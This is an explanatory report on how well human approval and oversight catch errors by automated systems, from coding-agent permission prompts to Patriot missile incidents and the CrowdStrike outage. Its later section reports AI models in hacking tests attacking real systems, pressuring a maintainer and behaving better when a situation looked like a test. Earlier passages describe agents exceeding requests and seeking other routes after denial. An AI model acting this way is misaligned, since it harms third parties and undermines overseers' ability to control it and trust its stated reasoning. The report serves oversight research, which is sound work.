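People also find it hard to stay alert for rare events. If the plant's program makes ten proposals a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, an engineer who reviews them all will see a wrong one about every 100 days. Nearly every check will confirm that the program was right.

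Approvers may also lose the skills they need. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the unusual situations that demand the most skill. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids for a supervisory control task. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but people who had used the most automated one had trouble when they returned to manual work.

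Time pressure and many false alarms, as in the base-rate example, can lead analysts to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) point out that accidents in highly technical workplaces often result from inadequate responses to available alarms. The same analyst might ignore alarms and approve almost every proposed action, because both clear a queue quickly.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

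The largest recent experiment on approval concerns coding agents, which use language models to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check that uses a trained classifier to review each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

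The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have become less vigilant, but testers who approved everything without reading it may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

These testers would have added little as a second check. The automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of them (5.2%), which would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the automated check caught, so the two tended to miss the same commands, which is the positive covariance described earlier.

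Anthropic used the results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, where a dangerous command could not damage anything of theirs. Developers may be more careful with their own files. But in ordinary use, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

Users of the product approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

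Permission prompts often leave out what an approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

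Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Some also found that agents did more than asked while staying within the permissions granted. Refusing a request may not stop an agent, because agents look for another route after a person denies one.

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those.

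A second group, which had an automated reviewer, blocked about 54% of the excessive actions. A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not make participants more careful, and the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went through, they had approved 133 when asked.

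Yan's participants may have caught more errors than Anthropic's testers because two in five actions were wrong, because the prompts described consequences in plain words, or because they had only 18 actions to review. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

### Security analysts and a wrong "not malicious"

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial of a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 real emails. The first group worked without the agent. The second saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it labeled malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order as the second but did not know an AI was involved. Bono planted one wrong "malicious" verdict and one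 wrong "not malicious" verdict in each queue.

| Emails | Analysts without the agent | Analysts who saw its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 82% judged correctly | 88% judged correctly |
| Harmless, agent correct | 65% judged correctly | 86% judged correctly |
| Harmless, agent says malicious | 48% misjudged | 54% misjudged |
| Malicious, agent says not malicious | 17% misjudged | 46% misjudged |

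When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack. Bono found no significant effect when the agent wrongly called an email malicious, and concludes that analysts do not accept such verdicts without question. But each analyst saw only one of these errors, so the data are also compatible with an increase of up to about 25 percentage points in analysts' error rate.

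The agent's help may still be worth the extra misses. Each queue contained 19 harmless emails that the agent had cleared correctly. Analysts who saw its verdicts judged about four more of these correctly, but they also missed 0.29 more malicious emails per queue. On these figures, the verdicts do more good than harm unless missing an attack is at least 14 times as bad as misjudging a harmless email. In the trial's scoring, a missed attack was four times as bad, which seems low for an email that could let an intruder into a power company. The order of the emails also differed between the two groups, so the verdicts may not explain the whole difference.

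In normal use, the product closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would probably agree with the agent. However, analysts who saw the wrong "not malicious" verdicts still caught 54% of these attacks, whereas closing the emails automatically would catch none. The case for closing them is that it saves time. In the trial, analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent flagged found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The agent had made no errors on the trial's emails before Bono planted some.

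### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, performed a military task. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and others received none. Participants could then change their answer.

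How likely people were to change their answer after advice from the AI depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge, experience and familiarity. The chance was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The estimate for the most knowledgeable is uncertain because only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

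Skill at the task also mattered, as people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. These percentages measure the influence of both right and wrong advice, so a low figure is not necessarily good.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%.

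This result is encouraging for armed forces that rely on human judgement, but training is only one possible cause. The cadets also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the comparison group, and took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people who choose a military career. The participants also did not face an enemy or have a superior officer waiting for an answer.

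Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who kept their first answer because the advice agreed with it.

### Why a better machine can make a worse team

Many experiments find that people rely on a good machine too little. Signal detection theory, which models mathematically how people and instruments tell signals from noise, helps explain why this matters. It measures a detector's sensitivity, d′, as the difference between its average readings for attacks and for harmless events, divided by the typical random variation in its readings. If attacks and harmless events are equally common, a detector can be right 69% of the time with a d′ of 1 and 93% of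 the time with a d′ of 3.

Suppose the plant's engineer has a d′ of 1 and the program a d′ of 3, and their errors are independent. If each could report exactly how strong the evidence looked, the best combination of their judgments would have a d′ of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. The table shows how well different ways of combining their judgments would perform.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
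| Engineer alone | 69% |
| Program alone | 93% |
| Both, weighted in the best possible way | 94% |
| Both, with equal weight | 92% |
| Program, except that the engineer decides alone in a random quarter of cases | 87% |

The engineer can improve the result by at most one percentage point but can easily lower it by several. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* for aids that only answer yes or no. A person and such an aid together often perform only slightly better than the better of the two alone, and adding a person to a highly sensitive system can worsen its performance.

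Laboratory results fit this account. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people used aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but people gave them too little weight. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, found that performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable or the task most difficult. Starke and Baber's *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* tested 36 participants on a fraud detection task and found that they systematically followed an aid only if they knew it to be 100% reliable.

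In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the same pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. It suggests that people responsible for a decision feel they need to contribute something, and that they underestimate the machine even after seeing its accuracy. They also can't easily tell which of its answers are wrong, so an engineer who knows that the program is wrong in one of 20 cases still has to guess which one.

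*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better but improved it when the person was better. An organisation therefore needs to know whether the person or the AI is better at a task before it can expect human approval to help, and this may change when it updates the AI.

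These experiments seem to contradict the ones in which people approved dangerous commands. The results probably differ because the laboratory participants had to examine every case and give their own answer, so following their own judgement took no extra effort. A developer facing a permission prompt has not yet formed a judgement, and approving is the easiest way to continue working.

### What practitioners would hand over

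Roch, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, interviewed 27 cybersecurity experts, 16 of whom ran security for a whole organisation. They distinguished five levels of autonomy: decision support, human approval, human veto, and two levels of unattended operation (automation that keeps people informed, and full automation).

The experts were open to using AI in certain areas, and discussed tasks including summarising information, managing configurations, enforcing policies and monitoring networks. They would choose the level of autonomy according to the risk, the benefit, the context and their trust in the system, and wanted more transparency where the risk or responsibility was high. Roch and colleagues sum up one attitude as "Never trust, and verify". The presentation includes no count of how many experts would accept each level of autonomy for each task, so it lists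 their considerations without measuring support for autonomous response.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), mostly about using AI to develop software. Nearly all said human approval was the current norm, and many expected to move to supervision, in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. A consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted humans in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

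The consultant also described a case in which engineers gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In a test environment, the vehicle strayed off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The consultant blamed the skipped tests rather than autonomy itself.

The one interviewee from defence, who works on surveillance, did not expect the same transition under current rules, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do. The interviewee thought the law would change quickly in an active conflict. Human approval might then disappear when people had the least time to test its replacement.

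Several interviewees also worried about skills. One from a bank described staff who let AI do their core thinking and then could no longer judge its output. Another expected AI to make senior engineers more productive but junior ones less effective, because juniors lack the knowledge to check what it produces. If so, organisations that move staff from doing the work to supervising AI may eventually run short of people who can supervise it. Eighteen interviews can't show how common these problems are or whether supervision will work as expected.

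### Which remedies have measured effects

Explanations can help people but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment on predicting medical emergencies. More accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was badly wrong, performance collapsed, even though participants also saw data that did not support its prediction. In Bono's trial, the wrong "not malicious" verdicts came with plausible explanations, which may have contributed to the misses. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently.

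Displaying the machine's confidence has not solved the problem either. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made poor use of an aid with a d′ of 3, even though it gave an estimate of its certainty with every answer. In-Mind suggests that simple categories such as "low" and "high" might work better than percentages. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. But the experimenters had assigned these descriptions at random, so the advice was no more likely to be correct. The result shows that cadets pay attention to information about testing, but it does not show that the information improves their decisions.

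Some researchers recommend that people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. The aircraft experiments used this method, and their participants followed wrong advice less often than Bono's analysts missed wrongly cleared emails. But the tasks were very different, and the aircraft experiments had no comparison group because all the participants answered first. The method also takes time, because the engineer has to investigate every case as if there were no program.

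An organisation could also keep approvers alert by regularly planting errors. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays. Anthropic and Bono planted errors only to measure how many of them people catch, and did not test whether planting them regularly improves vigilance. Planted errors would at least make wrong proposals less rare and give engineers feedback that they otherwise get only after an accident.

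A second approver helps if the two people make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, but two who each catch 13.6% would catch only about 25%. Real approvers will probably do worse, because they find the same cases difficult and may check less carefully when they know a colleague is also checking. In the benchmarking experiment, pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and a machine did, but the pairs were solving a detection task together rather than signing the same form in turn.

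An organisation can also ask for fewer approvals and check more carefully. Ghanem argues that auditing a sample of actions within strict limits catches more errors than approving every action at high volume. Suppose a program takes 1,000 actions and ten are wrong. A tired approver who reviews all of them and catches 5% of the errors would stop 0.5 errors on average. An auditor who reviews 100 at random and catches 60% of the errors among them would find 0.6 on average. But an audit finds errors after the action, so it is suitable only where the organisation can undo the damage. Ghanem also recommends scheduling regular practice for the people who may have to intervene.

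Some designers would rather have the machine collect evidence than recommend a decision. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a security operations centre that gathers information from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst decides. Two researchers used it in their own work at the centre until they trusted its output enough to close cases with it. Other experienced analysts then had the option of using it for four months. A drafted report saves repetitive work and gives the analyst something to check, but it could still mislead if it omits an important log entry.

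### When approval protects and when it only reassures

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for claims that a person is in the loop when nobody has shown that the person has any effect. They argue that such claims can also have legal advantages. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a nominal reviewer may take those rights away from the people affected.

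*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a possible safeguard but warns that poor design can create an illusion of control. This happens when an organisation makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An overseer must be able to recognise when to intervene and have enough control to do it. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signed approval form is not enough to show that oversight works.

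The experiments with planted errors support both views.

| Decision | Share of proposals that were wrong | What the person could examine | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous coding command | One planted per session | The text of the command | 14% |
| Agent exceeds the user's request | 7 of 18 | A plain description of the action | About 60% |
| Malicious email cleared by the agent | 1 of 20 | The email, its links and attachments | 54% |
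| Harmless email flagged by the agent | 1 of 5 | The email, its links and attachments | 46% |

Approval worked best where people could compare the proposal with something they understood, such as their own request or the original email, and worst where they saw a technical command in a long series of almost identical prompts. How often errors occur probably matters too, but it can't fully explain the difference, because analysts caught a slightly larger share of the rare wrongly cleared emails than of the more common wrongly flagged ones. Even the higher detection rates would be low for an action that could stop a water supply. None of these experiments tested control-room operators who had to act within minutes.

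An engineer who gets a one-line request at three in the morning for permission to isolate the control server is closer to the developer with the coding command. The plant could help the engineer judge the request correctly by showing which files have changed, whether a backup is due to run, and which pumps would stop. It could then send false proposals during night shifts, without isolating anything, and count how many its engineers approve.

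## Incidents and records from systems in use

Some operators have had a minute to decide while believing a missile was coming at them, a situation that no experiment on approvers recreates. Inquiries have examined what these operators saw, what they knew and what they could have done. The inquiries cover few events, but they examine the equipment, training and orders together.

### Patriot and the Tornado

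Patriot is a US Army air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies each one by flight path and other features, and its launchers fire missiles at those classified as hostile. Its failures in 2003 are the best-documented failures of people supervising an automated weapon, although they did not involve machine learning, because engineers had programmed the classification rules by hand.

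*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot missile system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a human must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto shots. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies advised against automatic mode for engaging aircraft, and the Army's first guidance was not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of the defence.

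On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

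The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had never loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the other aircraft around them. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered false alarms only briefly.

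If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The crew also had almost nothing to check the computer against. The missing IFF reply must have looked like confirmation, but the computer had already counted it as a sign of a hostile missile. In the terms of the Eckhardt and Lee model, the same IFF fault made the case hard for both the computer and the crew.

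The American investigation was less critical. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. That account is accurate but incomplete, and it would be a poor guide to prevention because narrower criteria or a working link to headquarters might also have saved the aircraft.

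### A safeguard that fired the missile

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Patriot was designed to fire unless a person vetoed the shot, so this change in effect added a requirement for human approval.

Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. Near the end of its flight, this type of missile searches for the target with its own seeker. With no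 ballistic missile there, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

The operators could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers this unfair because the board was judging, with hindsight, people who had done what the Army trained them to do.

The officer understood the order as "get ready", but the system processed it as a command to fire. Something similar could happen at the water plant. Suppose the engineers pause the security program during maintenance, and the program queues the isolations it would have carried out. An engineer who switches it back on only to resume monitoring could trigger those isolations and disconnect a dozen machines.

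The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. The restriction therefore removed the danger to friendly aircraft but also much of the protection against missiles. Patriot did not fire again in that phase of the war, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

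### How often Patriot was wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Hawley (2007) considered the same events in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* and judged the error rate unacceptable, because two of the 11 engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft.

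The rate depends on the denominator. The board reports 41,000 coalition flights but says only that possible sightings of friendly aircraft were "in the millions", so the last row of the table assumes two million.

| Friendly aircraft shot down, as a share of | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft | 2 million (assumed) | 1 in a million |

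This is an example of the base-rate problem. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so a system that almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile could still direct nearly one in five of its engagements at friendly aircraft. The error rate per flight would matter most to aircrew, while an officer deciding whether to confirm a shot would care about the rate per engagement. The 18% figure is also imprecise, because two errors in 11 engagements would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%, if the engagements were independent.

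Soldiers had reported close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, and a series of operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information was never included in the crews' training. Hawley had described the risks of such automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

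The Army has since added similar situations to its training and teaches crews to question the computer's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He accepts automatic mode because people could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles, but he objects to calling a system supervised when the person at the console lacks the skill to overrule it.

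### The CrowdStrike update

Security companies send out new detection patterns constantly, and many customers let them install automatically because attackers also act quickly. CrowdStrike's Falcon, a widely used security product, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor almost everything a computer does, but an error can crash the whole machine.

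At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a small update file containing new patterns, and computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected devices included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash occurred because one of the new patterns used 21 pieces of information, but the program on the customer's computer supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of a list in memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's engineers write these patterns themselves, and the company describes the patterns as separate from its AI models.

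Several checks had failed to detect the fault. All the patterns in the company's 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st position, so the tests never required the program to read that value. A separate validation tool was built on the assumption that the 21st value existed. Four earlier updates of the same kind had also worked on customers' computers between March and April, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

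None of the four earlier successful updates used the 21st value, so they included no trials of the condition that mattered. Counting them as trials would give a misleadingly low estimate of the risk. If each had reached 8.5 million computers, there would have been 34 million installations without a crash, and the zero-failure formula would put the probability of a crash below about 1 in 11 million.

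CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that technicians needed direct access to each machine to repair it. About 99% of the affected product's installations were back online ten days later.

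Customers could choose to run the program one or two releases behind the latest version, which gave them a form of human approval over these slower changes. The setting did not apply to the pattern files, which changed faster and were installed without any opportunity for customers to object. Either kind of change could disable a computer.

CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they install them. Computers crashed soon after loading the file, so a short trial on 1% of the affected machines would probably have exposed the fault and limited the damage to about 85,000 of them. Staging delays protection for the other 99% when a new attack is spreading, but this update was meant to collect data on possible new techniques, so an hour's delay would have mattered little.

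### Automatic blocks on legitimate users

CrowdStrike's file crashed computers by accident. In April 2025, a security feature of Microsoft's login service, Entra, responded as designed to a false signal and locked out legitimate users.

Microsoft Entra can flag an account whose password appears to have leaked, and an organisation can have such accounts blocked. According to the security company SOCRadar, Microsoft found that it had mistakenly been logging short-lived tokens that keep users signed in. The tokens then became invalid, setting off alerts and locking out a small percentage of users between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that the affected accounts had unique passwords and that Microsoft gave customers differing explanations.

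Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) was written by an administrator whose own account was hit by such a block. The administrator suspected a false alarm but changed the password anyway, because that was the easiest way to restore access. This was sensible, since changing a password takes a few minutes and there was no need to find out first whether the old one had leaked, but an engineer whose control server has been wrongly isolated has no equally easy way to recover.

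The block apparently happened on Saturday 19 April, the day before the period Microsoft gave. Either that period was too short or this block had another cause, and the administrator had no way to tell which.

A machine learning model was involved in a larger outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. The model scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot, and customers use the scores to decide which visitors to block. According to ilert, which sells incident management software, a change to database permissions duplicated entries in a file that the model needs. The file doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit. Cloudflare's newer servers returned errors. The older ones kept running but gave scores of zero, so customers' rules blocked real people as bots.

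The fault was in the software around the model, which replaced a missing score with the score for a definite bot. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed this, because the model had not misclassified anyone. At the water plant, engineers could test for the same fault by cutting off the data to the security program and checking that the program reports "unknown" rather than an attack.

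Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports that Cloudflare's staff at first thought they were under attack. The network rebuilt the file every five minutes, and parts of the network alternated between working and failing, which may have made the fault look deliberate. Staff corrected the misdiagnosis by investigating further. A defence program authorised to act on its first diagnosis could have started isolating healthy machines.

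### AI models that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that testers had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

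The testers had intended the models to attack only simulated machines. Once the connection was open, the models would keep to that limit only if they recognised that something had gone wrong, and they did not act on the signs that it had.

An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that giving a model better information about where it is may not be enough to solve this. In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said that attacking would be harmful when the testers asked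 it separately.

The model could therefore act wrongly in a situation it had assessed correctly when asked. This matters for any assurance case that uses a model's interview answers or written explanations as evidence of how it will behave. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when a situation looks like a test to them, and the replay alone is not enough to determine how much.

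These results do not give an error rate for defensive software, because the testers were measuring hacking ability and the institute had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse. Four incidents are also weak evidence of how often models exceed their limits without the number of tests in which they stayed inside them. The incidents do show that telling a model its operating limits is a weak way to enforce them. If the water plant's engineers run a drill in which the security program may isolate any device, they should physically disconnect the program from the working network and test that the connection is gone.

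Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the break-outs involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as near misses. He says AI can now find and exploit a weakness in 15 minutes, while operators take months to discover an incident and recover. Simonovich has a commercial interest in the subject and gives no source for either figure. But if the figures are even roughly right, they strengthen the case for both faster defence and stricter limits on what the defending software can reach.

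### Ten military AI projects

Whether the armed forces will notice such failures depends on whether they keep watching a system after they field it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into this in a review published on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials about ten of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is developing. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

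- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, a set of six principles from a 2021 memo.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The other four projects may have safer systems or may have looked for risks less carefully, so the six that identified risks are not necessarily the worst. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are guidance rather than rules.

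The answers about monitoring are more troubling. "Don't know" leaves open the possibility of monitoring, but someone has to plan and pay for it before a system enters service. Without monitoring, drift can go unnoticed and there will never be a record that could justify giving the system more authority. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Even if the GAO had picked the projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with between about 7% and 65% of all projects.

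The office that helps to teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were occupied in February 2026. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the understaffing and define more clearly the responsibilities of the office that oversees responsible AI. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment.

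### How long people can manage without the system

An organisation can tolerate a wrong automated action more easily if it can keep working while it repairs the damage. The CrowdStrike outage was an unplanned test of this. Tully and colleagues found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. They identified 1,098 affected services, and 239 of these dealt directly with patients. Those 239 included access to health records, medical scans and fetal monitoring. Most of the hospitals whose outages they could time recovered within six hours, but about 8% had outages of more than 48 hours.

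Hospitals have procedures for working without computers, but Tully and colleagues cite research showing that staff are often poorly prepared for them and that medical errors become more likely when staff use them. Their own study measured which services went offline, not what happened to patients, so it can't show how well the procedures worked.

Among 52 healthcare organisations whose health-record connections failed, the median outage was 5.1 hours and a quarter lasted longer than 8.1 hours. If the water plant's outages followed the same pattern, local controllers that can run the pumps for eight hours would run out of time in about one case in four, and staff would have to operate the pumps by hand. Hospitals and water plants differ a great deal, but staff who have only ever practised for an afternoon would have little idea how they would manage on the second day of an outage.

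The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, argues that the ability to keep operating through a disruption should become a central aim of American policy on AI security. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from industry, government and the security field.

### What field records leave out

Accident reports alone cannot show how well human supervision works, because they record failures and hardly anyone counts the occasions on which the same system worked. The number of enemy missiles Patriot engaged is known, but not how often it classified a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire. The two shootdowns are consistent with only two such errors, both missed by the operators, in which case supervision was worthless. They are also consistent with 200 errors, of which the operators caught 99%, in which case supervision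 saved 198 aircraft.

Near misses could fill this gap if people reported them, but an operator who cancels a wrong action in time may see no reason to record it, or may fear being blamed. The close calls of 1991 are known only from anecdotes, and the Army came out of that war more confident in the system than before.

False containments can be even harder to count because they may look like successes. When a user changes a password after a false alert, the alert disappears just as it would if the password had leaked, so a security team that counts resolved alerts would record a prevented theft. The engineers at the water plant would have to investigate a sample of the isolations that nobody complained about to learn how many were necessary.

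Some failures go unmeasured because nobody is responsible for measuring them. No public health system monitors hospitals' computers, so Tully and colleagues inferred the outages by repeatedly scanning hospital networks from outside, using a tool they had built to watch for ransomware. They could not determine the purpose of many of the services that failed.

Secrecy is a further problem with military records. The Defense Science Board published a summary of a few pages but kept its full report on Patriot classified. Even with access to secret material, the Board often had too little data to establish exact causes. Publication is also slow. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database show that the findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to come out. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee describes another friendly-fire incident of March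 2003, for which the inquiry was complete by that December but not published until February 2006. The armed forces may have shared the lessons internally in the meantime, but outside researchers and other users of similar systems had to wait.

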